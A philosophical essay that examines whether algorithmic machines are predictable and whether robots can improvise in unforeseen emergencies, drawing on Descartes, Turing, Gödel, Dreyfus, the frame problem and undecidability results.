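# Is machine cognition algorithmic and predictable, and can robots respond creatively in emergencies?

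## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut off nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, including some in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025).

Whether a machine can cope with an event that nobody planned for is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and it is several centuries older than the driverless car. The usual reason for doubt is that a machine only carries out instructions, so that it can deal with what its makers provided for and with nothing else. Ada Lovelace gave the thought its best-known form in the 1840s, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Applied to robots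 in emergencies, the doubt becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Machine cognition is algorithmic: a machine arrives at its actions by following exact instructions, step by step.
2. Whatever is algorithmic is predictable.
3. Whatever is predictable cannot be creative.
4. Emergencies need creative responses.

Therefore robots cannot respond well in emergencies.

Here, a creative response is an action that is new to the agent, that nobody prepared for the situation, and that works. For example, a driver whose brakes fail responds creatively if he thinks, for the first time, of scraping along the guard rail and slows the car that way, even if many other drivers have done the same.

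The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between premises. People sometimes improvise their way out of trouble, but if human thinking is algorithmic, premises 2 and 3 together imply that no one ever does, so at least one of them must be false. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain how human thought is more than an algorithm. Premise 4 is also unclear about how many emergencies need a creative response. If all of them do, robots fail in every emergency, but if only a few do, the conclusion applies only to those, and a robot might still do better than people in the rest.

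### Two complaints about prediction

People who worry about robot safety often make the opposite complaint, that machines are unpredictable. If some algorithms are not predictable, a machine in a new situation may do something nobody foresaw, which is dangerous in a car or a surgical robot. Both complaints appear in an essay by Shin-ichiro Inaba in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* (Morioka 2023). Inaba observes that robots in Isaac Asimov's early stories carry out tasks flawlessly but cannot change, grow or create, while error-prone humans make the mental leaps. He adds that Asimov probably did not anticipate machines that learn from statistics, and that such machines sometimes go beyond what people expect or understand.

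A machine cannot be both predictable and unpredictable to the same observer in the same situation and the same sense, so anyone who makes both complaints must be using "predictable" in two senses. A system is *predictable in detail* when an observer can say beforehand which action it will take. It is *predictable in outcome* when an observer can say beforehand what result or range of results it will produce, without knowing each action.

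An observer can sometimes predict the outcome of a machine's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, or the reverse. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that he will lose, but not what the program's tenth move will be. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. He wrote that one might decide it is safest to stop, but that some further difficulty may arise from that decision later. An observer who knows that a car always stops at a faulty light can predict its action exactly, but may be unable to say whether stopping will keep everyone safe, hold up an ambulance or cause a collision from behind.

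A machine can therefore be too predictable in one sense and too unpredictable in another, or it can be neither. The complaint about excessive predictability is mostly about detail, because designers who could list every action beforehand must already have thought of every situation that calls for one. The complaint about unpredictability is mostly about outcome, since a passenger cares less about which way the car swerves than about whether anyone gets hurt. Premise 3 is plausible only if "predictable" means predictable in detail. Colleagues of a good paramedic can count on her to stabilise a patient, and she can still be ingenious in how she does it.

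Calling a robot "predictable" means little without specifying who is doing the predicting. An engineer with the program and a full record of its inputs can predict things that a pedestrian at the kerb cannot.

### Descartes's version

The earliest clear version of the argument, in René Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* (1637), does not use the idea of predictability. Descartes imagined machines that looked like humans and copied their actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests to tell them apart from people. The first was language. A machine might utter words when touched in a certain place, or even cry out that it was hurt, but it could not arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said in its presence. The second was action in general. Such machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others.

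Descartes argued that a machine acts from the arrangement of its parts and needs a particular arrangement for each particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used on every occasion. Because life presents so many different situations, he concluded that it was "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, for any machine to have enough arrangements to act in all of them as reason enables people to act. He did not count excellence at one task as evidence of reason. He compared animals to clocks, which keep time more exactly than any person, and he took animals' superior skill at some things, together with their helplessness at others, as a sign that they had no reason at all.

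From this he concluded that the reasoning soul could not arise from the power of matter and that God must have created it separately. He also concluded that since the soul did not depend on the body, it was not liable to die with the body.

Descartes's step from machines to the soul rests on an estimate of how much a mechanism can hold, which he made in an age of clockwork. Hubert Dreyfus, one of artificial intelligence's sharpest critics, pointed this out in the 1970s in *What Computers Can't Do*. He wrote that the argument sounds plausible only if one assumes that a robot has fairly few possible states. A device with *n* on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible states, so 300 switches give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a modern chip has billions of switches. Dreyfus granted that a machine with so many states could, in principle, respond to what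 would look like an indefinite number of situations. But he objected that coping with new sorts of situation might depend on having an active, moving body and on practical involvement with the world, in which case a computer could still fail however many states it had.

Descartes's premise that each action needs its own arrangement is also doubtful. A child who knows the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add two numbers that no one has added before. A general procedure like this covers cases that its author never listed, and a machine can hold general procedures as well as particular ones. But life is less regular than addition, so the example doesn't show whether any procedure is general enough for "all the occurrences of life".

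Descartes was too confident in denying that a machine could produce fitting replies to whatever people said. Morioka quotes from a conversation, published by an engineer in 2022, in which Google's chatbot LaMDA gave apt replies to questions about its own nature. Morioka doubts that anything in LaMDA felt or experienced what the replies described, and he suspects that some of them only summarised human texts. But these doubts don't support Descartes's narrower claim that a machine couldn't even produce such replies.

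Morioka reads the argument as claiming that a machine has abilities only for situations its maker could imagine. He connects this claim to the frame problem, which computer scientists and philosophers named in the 1960s and 1970s. It is roughly the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter to a situation without checking every fact it has. On this reading, the argument can hold even if premise 2 is false, because a machine might be unpredictable and still have nothing useful to do when something new happens.

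### Algorithms and learned systems

An *algorithm* is a finite set of exact instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, such as the procedure for column addition. Something is *computable* if some algorithm can work it out, given enough time and memory. Perfect play at chess is computable because an algorithm could go through every possible game, but no computer anyone could build would finish.

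A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same result from the same starting state and input. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but a program can follow exact instructions and still not be, if it takes random numbers from a physical source. A deterministic robot may never repeat itself in practice, because its cameras never record exactly the same picture twice. Determinism depends only on the system, but predictability also depends on the observer, who may not know the starting state or the program, or may not have time to work through it.

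Lovelace had in mind instructions that a person writes out. Most of the robots now under discussion contain *learned systems*, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data. For example, a very simple *policy*, the part of a robot that maps what it observes to what it does, might set a car's brake by the formula *brake = w × closing speed*. Here 1 means full braking, the speed is in metres per second, and *w* is a parameter, a number that training can adjust. Suppose that in one recording a human driver closed on an obstacle at 10 metres per second and pressed the brake halfway, to 0.5. If *w* starts at 0.02, the formula gives 0.2, which is 0.3 too low. The training program squares this error and calculates the slope of the square with respect to *w*, which is 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) × 10 = −6. It then moves *w* a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.001, *w* rises to 0.026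 and the brake to 0.26, which is closer to what the driver did. After many such steps over many recordings, *w* settles near 0.05, provided that the other drivers braked in a similar way. Real systems have millions or billions of parameters, and some learn from a score for how well an action turned out instead of from a human example, but they also learn through small corrections.

Nobody wrote "brake halfway at 10 metres per second" into this program, but once training has fixed *w*, the car calculates its braking by exact arithmetic. A learned system therefore satisfies premise 1 as fully as a hand-written program. Turing distinguished "rules of conduct", precepts such as stopping at red lights that a person can know and act on, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a body whether or not its owner knows them. He agreed that no set of rules of conduct could cover every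 eventuality, even for traffic lights. He denied that this showed people not to be machines, because the lack of complete rules of conduct is not evidence that complete laws of behaviour are lacking. A learned system is a machine governed by exact arithmetic that quite possibly contains no rule of conduct a person could read.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training data came from, and how often each one occurs. If the recordings include a hundred thousand working traffic lights and thirty dark ones, the dark ones have had very little effect on the parameters. A situation that differs from those the data represent is *out of distribution*. Suppose every recording in the toy example came from city streets, and the car now closes on an obstacle at 40 metres per second. The formula still gives an answer, 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is twice the car's maximum braking. Nothing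 in the arithmetic marks this result as worse than the others. The problem is easy to see in a formula with one parameter, but nobody can find it by reading through a billion of them.

### Three kinds of emergency

The word "emergency" covers events that make very different demands. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), a study of control systems for complex plants, sorts events by whether they are familiar to the operators and whether the designers anticipated them. Operators meet familiar events often and have the skills to handle them. Designers anticipate some unfamiliar events and build in help for them. When an unfamiliar event was not anticipated, the operators have to improvise. A slightly different division is useful for robots, because an event that nobody anticipated may still consist entirely of familiar things.

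Some emergencies are foreseen and rehearsed. Airline pilots practise for an engine failure after take-off until the response is routine, and office staff hold fire drills. People have already worked out what to do, and an original idea is more likely to do harm than good. Premise 4 is false for these emergencies, and a machine that is predictable in detail is well suited to them.

Others are new combinations of familiar parts. Thirty known faults can occur in 435 different pairs and 4,060 different threes, and no training programme rehearses them all. The San Francisco blackout was largely of this kind. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes cars designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but this outage darkened signals all over the city and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), also knocked out mobile networks.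 Sometimes a general procedure handles the new combination, as column addition handles new numbers. At other times the prepared responses conflict, for instance when stopping is the cautious choice but an approaching fire engine needs the lane, and a person or machine has to work out a new response.

A wholly new emergency contains something for which neither the operators nor the designers have a concept, as when doctors see the first patients with an unknown disease. Descartes's doubt is strongest here, because a set of arrangements for known situations may include none that fits. But a prepared action can still be right. Doctors can isolate a patient before they identify the illness, and an operator can often shut down a machine without diagnosing the fault.

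A learned system's training data may not match what its designers foresaw. The recordings may leave out a danger the engineers discussed at length and include several hundred examples of one they never thought of. To say which kind of emergency a robot faces, one has to know both what it trained on and what its designers had in mind.

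## Can human-level cognition be reduced to an algorithm?

Since people do sometimes improvise, the argument against robots in emergencies works only if human thinking is more than an algorithm.

The claim that human-level cognition can be reduced to an algorithm is hard to assess because "reduce" has several meanings. The claim may mean that thinking is itself the running of an algorithm. It may mean that an algorithm could simulate thinking by copying its steps, or the brain events behind them, as a weather program simulates the movement of air. Or it may mean that an algorithm could match the results of thinking by any method, as a pocket calculator gives the same products as a schoolchild but works in binary and copies nothing in the child's head.

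A robot in an emergency needs to match only the results of human thinking. People trapped in a burning building need it to choose the right door, whether its choosing is thought, a copy of thought or neither. Rapaport (2022) argues similarly in *Will AI Succeed?* that artificial intelligence researchers need to show only that what the brain does is computable, not that the brain is a computer. So even a sound argument that thinking is not an algorithm might give no reason to expect the robot to choose badly.

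### The case that an algorithm could do it

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of calculating by rule. Turing's was an imaginary machine that reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of symbol and state, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. According to the *Church–Turing thesis*, a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion. Mathematicians accept it largely because Church's definition, Turing's and several others cover exactly the same functions despite looking quite different.

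The thesis concerns people calculating with pencil and paper, which is a small part of what brains do. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, warns that many people mistake the thesis for a law of physics. Applying it to the brain requires a further claim about nature. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist in finite form. He had a quantum computer in mind, and his principle is an unproven conjecture. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe and reject the resulting argument that a computer can simulate a brain. The argument assumes that the brain is a finite physical system, that its changes follow physical laws, and that a universal computer can simulate any such system to any accuracy.

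A simulation of a brain wouldn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a small error in a simulated nurse's brain doubled every tenth of a second. After three seconds it would be about a billion times larger, and the simulated nurse might reach for a different instrument than the real nurse would. But real brains are warm and noisy, so the real nurse might also act differently if she lived through the same moment twice. Her competence doesn't depend on disturbances that small. A simulation that diverged from her could be just as competent, although it would be useless for predicting her particular actions.

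Rapaport also argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a mathematical or logical argument could show that cognition isn't computable. Proofs of this kind exist for other problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, but none for cognition has won general acceptance. He concludes that there is no known logical reason to think artificial intelligence will fail, which is weaker than claiming it will succeed.

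Rapaport later qualifies this point. Cognition is a vague notion, and a mathematical proof needs a precise one, so perhaps nobody could prove cognition non-computable even if it were. In that case, the lack of such a proof is only weak evidence that cognition is computable. He suggests taking abilities such as vision or reasoning one at a time and seeing whether someone can write a program that has them.

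Even if the argument that human-level cognition can be reduced to an algorithm succeeds, it gives engineers very little they can use. If a person can tell apart only finitely many situations in a lifetime, then a table with a good response to every possible history of experience would match anything the person could do, and looking up a response in a table is an algorithm. Descartes's machine with an arrangement for every occasion would be such a table. But even a table of responses to single pictures made of 1,000 black or white dots would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹.

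Simulating a brain particle by particle is hardly more practical. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that it contains roughly 10²⁶ particles. Storing one byte for each would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives, and no one knows how to measure the starting state. The argument from physics supports the existence of a suitable algorithm, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is short, that anyone will find it, or that a machine could run it fast enough to respond to an emergency.

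### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas published the best-known attempt to prove that the mind is not an algorithm. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system can't prove. Roughly, he constructed a statement equivalent to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved it, the statement would be false, so a system that proves only truths can't prove it, and the statement is therefore true. Lucas argued that every machine is a formal system, so for any machine there is a truth that we can see but the machine can't produce.

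The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in the 1980s and 1990s. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sets out a version that uses calculations instead of proofs. Suppose that a procedure A contains every sound method mathematicians have for establishing that a calculation will never end. All the calculations that take a single whole number as input can be listed as C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Given two numbers *p* and *n*, A stops if it establishes that Cₚ(*n*) will never end.

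1. A makes no mistakes, so if A(*p*, *n*) stops, Cₚ(*n*) never stops.
2. Let *p* equal *n*. A(*n*, *n*) is now a calculation on a single number, so it must be somewhere in the numbered list. Call its position *k*, so that A(*n*, *n*) is the same calculation as Cₖ(*n*).
3. Let *n* equal *k*. Then A(*k*, *k*) and Cₖ(*k*) are the same calculation.
4. By step 1, if this calculation stops, it never stops. That is a contradiction, so it never stops.
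5. We have now established that Cₖ(*k*) never stops. A cannot establish this, because A(*k*, *k*) would have to stop in order to do so.

Mathematicians therefore know something that procedure A does not establish, although A was meant to contain all their methods. Penrose concluded that no such procedure captures mathematical understanding.

The usual reply is that step 4 works only if A is sound, meaning that it makes no mistakes. A mathematician who doesn't know that A is sound doesn't know that Cₖ(*k*) runs for ever, and a second machine with A's soundness as an extra axiom could draw the same conclusion as one who does. So either no algorithm captures how mathematicians reason, or one does and they cannot know that it is sound. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and since mathematicians make mistakes, it is not obvious that they can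 know their own reasoning is consistent.

Penrose's stated conclusion is that mathematicians don't use a *knowably* sound procedure, and Bishop reports that Penrose was struck that none of the commentators in one volume of replies disputed it. But someone who thinks the mind is an algorithm can also accept that conclusion. Penrose then asked where an algorithm that nobody could know to be sound might have come from. This question is easier to answer now than it was in 1994, because training routinely produces programs that no one can check line by line.

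According to Rapaport, most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong, though Bishop quotes the philosopher John Burgess's remark that they don't all agree on where the mistake lies. Turing anticipated part of the dispute in 1951. He thought that mathematicians' power to sometimes find an entirely new method comes with a risk of making mistakes. If he was right, a machine allowed to make mistakes might have that power too.

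The Gödel argument implies only that a machine will be unable to establish certain truths about its own methods of proof. A robot wouldn't have to decide whether its own reasoning is consistent before treating a patient, just as a paramedic doesn't.

### Dreyfus and the frame problem

In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has this fact in its memory but never works out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving trivial ones, for example that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot has a program for setting irrelevant consequences aside, and it is still setting aside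 thousands of them when its bomb explodes.

Dennett was illustrating the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces its history from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes to present-day chatbots. McCarthy and Hayes originally wanted an efficient way to represent what an action leaves unchanged. A program with 50 actions and 100 facts might need up to 5,000 separate statements to record which facts each action doesn't affect. Logicians later found much more compact methods. Dennett's version is harder because the robot also has to pick out the few consequences that matter. If ten things can happen at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. Programmers use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to eliminate most of them. But as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out, heuristics tend to depend on the type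 of problem, so a good rule for chess wouldn't help a robot respond to a fire.

Dreyfus thought that skilled people avoid the problem of working out which facts are relevant because they don't start from a list of facts. An experienced driver who feels her car slide on ice eases off the pedal before she has described the situation to herself. In his view, people's bodies, habits and concerns make some features of a situation stand out, and rules cannot replace them. A rule about what is relevant applies only in some circumstances, so a program would need another rule to recognise those circumstances, and then another for that one.

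This was a strong objection to the programs of the 1970s, which consisted largely of explicit facts and rules. It is weaker against learned systems. A network trained on recordings of driving puts each camera image through a fixed series of calculations, without proving anything about the colour of walls. In a well-trained network, the features that mattered in the recordings have a large effect on the result, and most others have very little. This is closer to Dreyfus's own description of skill than to the programs he attacked, but it is still an algorithm. In Turing's terms, Dreyfus may have shown that skill doesn't consist of rules of conduct, but exact laws of behaviour might still produce it.

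Part of the objection still holds, because a learned system's training data determines what it treats as relevant. Suppose that in all of a car's training recordings, the thin dark lines on the road are cracks or seams of tar. The network will learn to ignore such lines, and could then ignore a power cable brought down by a storm. Dreyfus raised a similar problem in the 1992 edition of his book, after neural networks had come back into favour. He argued that a network generalises as people do only if it treats the same things as alike, and he thought this might require a human-like body and human needs.

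There is evidence that networks classify objects differently from people. Bishop describes a 2018 experiment in which Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface designed to fool an image-recognition network. The network classified an ordinary toy turtle correctly almost every time, but it classified the altered one as a rifle from every viewpoint they tested, even though it still looked like a turtle to people. The experiment shows that a network can be accurate on ordinary pictures while relying on features that people would not use. Because the researchers induced the errors deliberately, the result doesn't measure how often such errors occur by accident, and the network is now old.

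If what remains of Dreyfus's objection is right, a machine should perform well until something becomes important that was never important in its data, and then overlook it without any sign of hesitation. People fail in a similar way when they look for cars at a junction and pull out in front of a motorcycle. So the objection is a reason to compare machines with people in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't show that every algorithm must do worse than people.

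### The mind as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no program will reproduce human intelligence, because nobody can obtain the mathematical model it would need. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm applies a mathematical model. But human intelligence comes from a complex system whose parts keep changing how they affect one another and whose range of possible states isn't fixed. Mathematics, they argue, can describe such a system only partly and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they don't claim that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

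The formal part of their argument uses the idea of *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if averaging one case over a long enough time gives the same result as averaging across all possible cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the bet looks profitable. But suppose four gamblers start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two rounds. They end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. Over many rounds, almost every gambler loses nearly everything, although the average keeps growing.

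Training a machine learning system makes its average error small on past data. This guarantees good performance later only if the later cases come from the same distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life they never do, because human life is non-ergodic. Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.

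The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is much less secure. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it exactly and calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, but this means that non-ergodicity alone cannot make a system impossible to model. Many people who learned to drive in Spain cope with a Norwegian winter, though they too had no guarantee that they would.

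Landgrebe and Smith also assume that a machine needs an adequate model of the human mind or its surroundings before it can act intelligently. Rapaport, replying to an earlier draft of their argument, objected that no one had shown that computational cognition requires modelling a complex system. A machine might get close enough to human results in some other way. Landgrebe and Smith themselves hold that the brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If a physical brain can do this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, they need a further argument to show that no artificial system could.

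They predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Taken literally, this is false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them, yet language models routinely answer newly worded questions.

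Some of the evidence that Landgrebe and Smith cite also counts against the literal prediction that machines cannot cope with unseen material. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems whose solutions had partly leaked into training data. When the newer SWE-bench Pro came out, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, which use code that is not publicly available. Landgrebe and Smith note that these problems are also longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap. But if the prediction were literally true, the score should have been close to zero. Landgrebe and Smith concede that failures on benchmarks do not establish that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

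A more cautious version of their prediction is that performance drops as situations become less like the training data. That is plausible, and many engineers who reject the impossibility claim would agree with it. Finding out how far performance drops requires measurement.

### Picking out what is relevant

Jaeger reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He distinguishes small worlds from large ones, using terms that go back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem is well defined, with a starting point, a goal and a finite set of routes between them. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and people have to work out what a problem is before they can solve it.

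According to Jaeger, an algorithm cannot, in general, define a problem. To do so, it would have to search for the relevant features of the situation. But a search needs a defined range of things to search through, and defining that range already requires knowing what is relevant, so the search cannot start. Living things can tell what is relevant because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them. Even a bacterium distinguishes food from poison. An algorithm has no stake in anything and gets its goals from outside, so Jaeger thinks it can only imitate intelligence, and he suggests renaming artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

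The bacterium is a doubtful example for Jaeger's purpose. Evolution gave it chemical mechanisms that respond to certain substances, so it doesn't find out what is relevant by reasoning, and a poison that its ancestors never encountered may kill it. Training can give a machine comparable responses, with a comparable weakness. If past selection can stop the regress for a bacterium, Jaeger needs to explain why past training couldn't stop it for a robot.

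The robot's goals would still come from people, as Jaeger could point out, but this hardly matters in an emergency, because a fire brigade can give its robot the goal it wants, which is to get people out. Jaeger takes an organism's main aim to be preserving itself, and a robot with that aim might make a poor rescuer.

Jaeger also describes an algorithm as confined to a world that its code and data define in advance. This is misleading for a robot with a camera, because a mattress falling onto the road changes the image the robot receives whether or not any engineer thought of mattresses. The robot may still fail to use that information, for the reasons Dreyfus gave.

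Unlike the argument from Gödel's theorem, Jaeger's implies that machines will behave worse than people in identifiable circumstances. He grants that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, but he doesn't expect them to compete at tasks that require common sense, involve ambiguous information or call for a new way of looking at the situation. An unforeseen emergency may involve all three. In conversation, chatbots already provide evidence against the strict version of his claim, since they can explain both meanings of a pun or ask what a vague request refers to. Even if this is mimicry, as Jaeger might say, a chatbot that finds the right meaning has done what the situation required. But this doesn't show that a robot could respond as well to a physical emergency such as a collapsing floor.

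### Understanding

Bishop holds that computation can never produce understanding. He relies partly on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does without understanding any Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics commonly reply that Searle is only one part of the system and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Bishop answers that Searle might respond suitably to a joke in Chinese but would never find it funny.

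Whichever side is right, the thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect, so it cannot show that a machine would answer badly. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) focus mainly on consciousness, and they accept that behaviour can look just like a genuine agent's from outside with no understanding behind it. They repeat Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But a program that controls a real fire hose sprays real water, whether or not it understands anything about fire.

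Bishop also argues that running a computation cannot be enough for conscious experience. A car's mileage counter can stand in for a machine that cycles through three states if one labels the readings 000000, 000001 and 000002 as the first, second and third states and then repeats the labels. Bishop extends this to any physical system over a limited period, so if running the right computation produced experience, experience would be everywhere. One objection is that the counter reproduces only a single run and would not have behaved differently if the input had been different. A robot in a fire must be able to respond to different inputs, because the right action depends on where the fire is.

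The behavioural failures Bishop describes come from particular programs. Apple's assistant Siri mishandled a request to add "a litre of books" to a shopping list, and within a day of Microsoft's launch of the chatbot Tay in 2016, users had led it to post racist messages. Current chatbots run on the same general kind of computer as Siri and can usually point out what is odd about the shopping request, which suggests that computation itself did not cause Siri's error.

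## Does following an algorithm make a machine predictable?

Premise 2, that whatever is algorithmic is predictable, owes much of its appeal to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". But she did not claim that people would know the engine's results beforehand. In the same notes, published in 1843, she pointed out that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as someone knew which operations to order. In one of her examples, several astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe disturbances in the moon's motion, and only 101 of their results agreed exactly. She expected the engine to eliminate such errors, which it could do only by producing numbers that nobody was sure of.

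### Surprise and ignorance

Turing thought a better objection than Lovelace's remark was that a machine can never take us by surprise, but he answered that machines often surprised him. He might assume, for instance, that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget that he had only assumed it, and be surprised when the experiment came out differently. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly suppose that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw, but nobody knows which.

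The example of the voltages is weaker than the general point because it depends on Turing's carelessness. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, calls such surprises trivial, since they come from our limited ability to store and process data. She also argues that surprise and originality often occur without each other. An artist may use wholly new methods and surprise nobody, and an attentive mother may be unable to predict what her toddler will do next without thinking the toddler original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because a computer that does something its programmers didn't intend has not thereby originated anything. The same entry defends Turing by arguing that people originate something in almost every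 conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. It adds that the critics had not shown that a computer couldn't do the same.

Turing could concede the point about originality and keep the point about prediction. Predictability depends on the observer, so even a surprise that comes only from ignorance counts against premise 2. But he went further in a 1951 radio broadcast, which Delacroix quotes. He said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to credit the machine with originating it. That is doubtful, because the cracks in a dropped plate can also form an interesting pattern that nobody anticipated, and we wouldn't credit the plate with originating it.

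A defender of premise 2 will answer that an observer with the program, the inputs and enough time could have predicted what the machine would do. This is true for some questions about the machine's behavior, but mathematicians have proved that others can't be answered in any amount of time.

### Questions that no program can always answer

One such question is whether a program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and input. A modern version of the proof goes as follows.

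1. Suppose somebody has written a program H that answers the question. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
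3. Now give D its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, although by assumption H is never wrong. So nobody can write H.

The proof works because D has access to a prediction about itself and does the opposite. Similarly, a customer who overhears the waiter guess that she will order the fish can order soup instead. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, mention a consequence that resembles Gödel's theorem: for every formal system, there is a program that never stops, although nobody can prove this within the system.

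In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything else a program might do. He proved what is now called Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant want a checker that can tell whether any given control program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P that has no access to the valve, they could write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if P stops. A checker that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

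This rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers use checkers that sometimes output "don't know", and they can also write programs in a restricted style that makes them easy to check. People can check very simple programs just by reading them. For example, a program whose only instruction is "close the valve" will never open it.

Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. A machine with N possible states and no new input must either stop within N steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle for ever. An observer can therefore find out whether it will ever stop by running it for N steps. But Turing estimated that the computer he was using in Manchester had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, and nobody could run a machine for that many steps.

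In practice, deadlines do more to make a robot predictable. Its controller has to issue a command within a fraction of a second, so an observer can find out the command by running a copy of the program for that long. Undecidability concerns questions without a deadline, such as whether the robot will ever do a certain thing.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to prove that for every autonomous system, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable. Azadi counts a system as autonomous if its internal state doesn't depend only on its present inputs, its internal logic contributes to its actions, and it can detect and change its surroundings. An ordinary lift seems to meet all three conditions. It stores which buttons people have pressed, returns to the ground floor on its own timer when nobody has called it, and moves people about. But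 the control unit of a four-floor lift may have only a few million states, so a computer can list them all and determine whether the lift will ever, for instance, open its doors between floors.

The proof avoids this counterexample by also assuming that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals and can use its surroundings as a tape of unlimited length. Such an agent can carry out any computation, so the undecidable question about it is the one Turing posed in 1936. The result depends entirely on the unlimited tape, and autonomy adds nothing to it. Azadi accepts that termination is decidable for machines with bounded memory, and lists the assumption of unlimited resources among the framework's limitations. Azadi also holds, following Jaeger, that artificial intelligence cannot have genuine autonomy. If so, the theorem does not apply to robots, though a robot with a memory and a camera appears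 to meet the three conditions as well as any animal does.

### Programs without shortcuts

Running a copy of a program is a slow way to predict what it will do. An astronomer can calculate where Venus will be on a given day in 2050 without tracking it until then, but for some programs nobody knows a way to work out a late step without going through the earlier ones.

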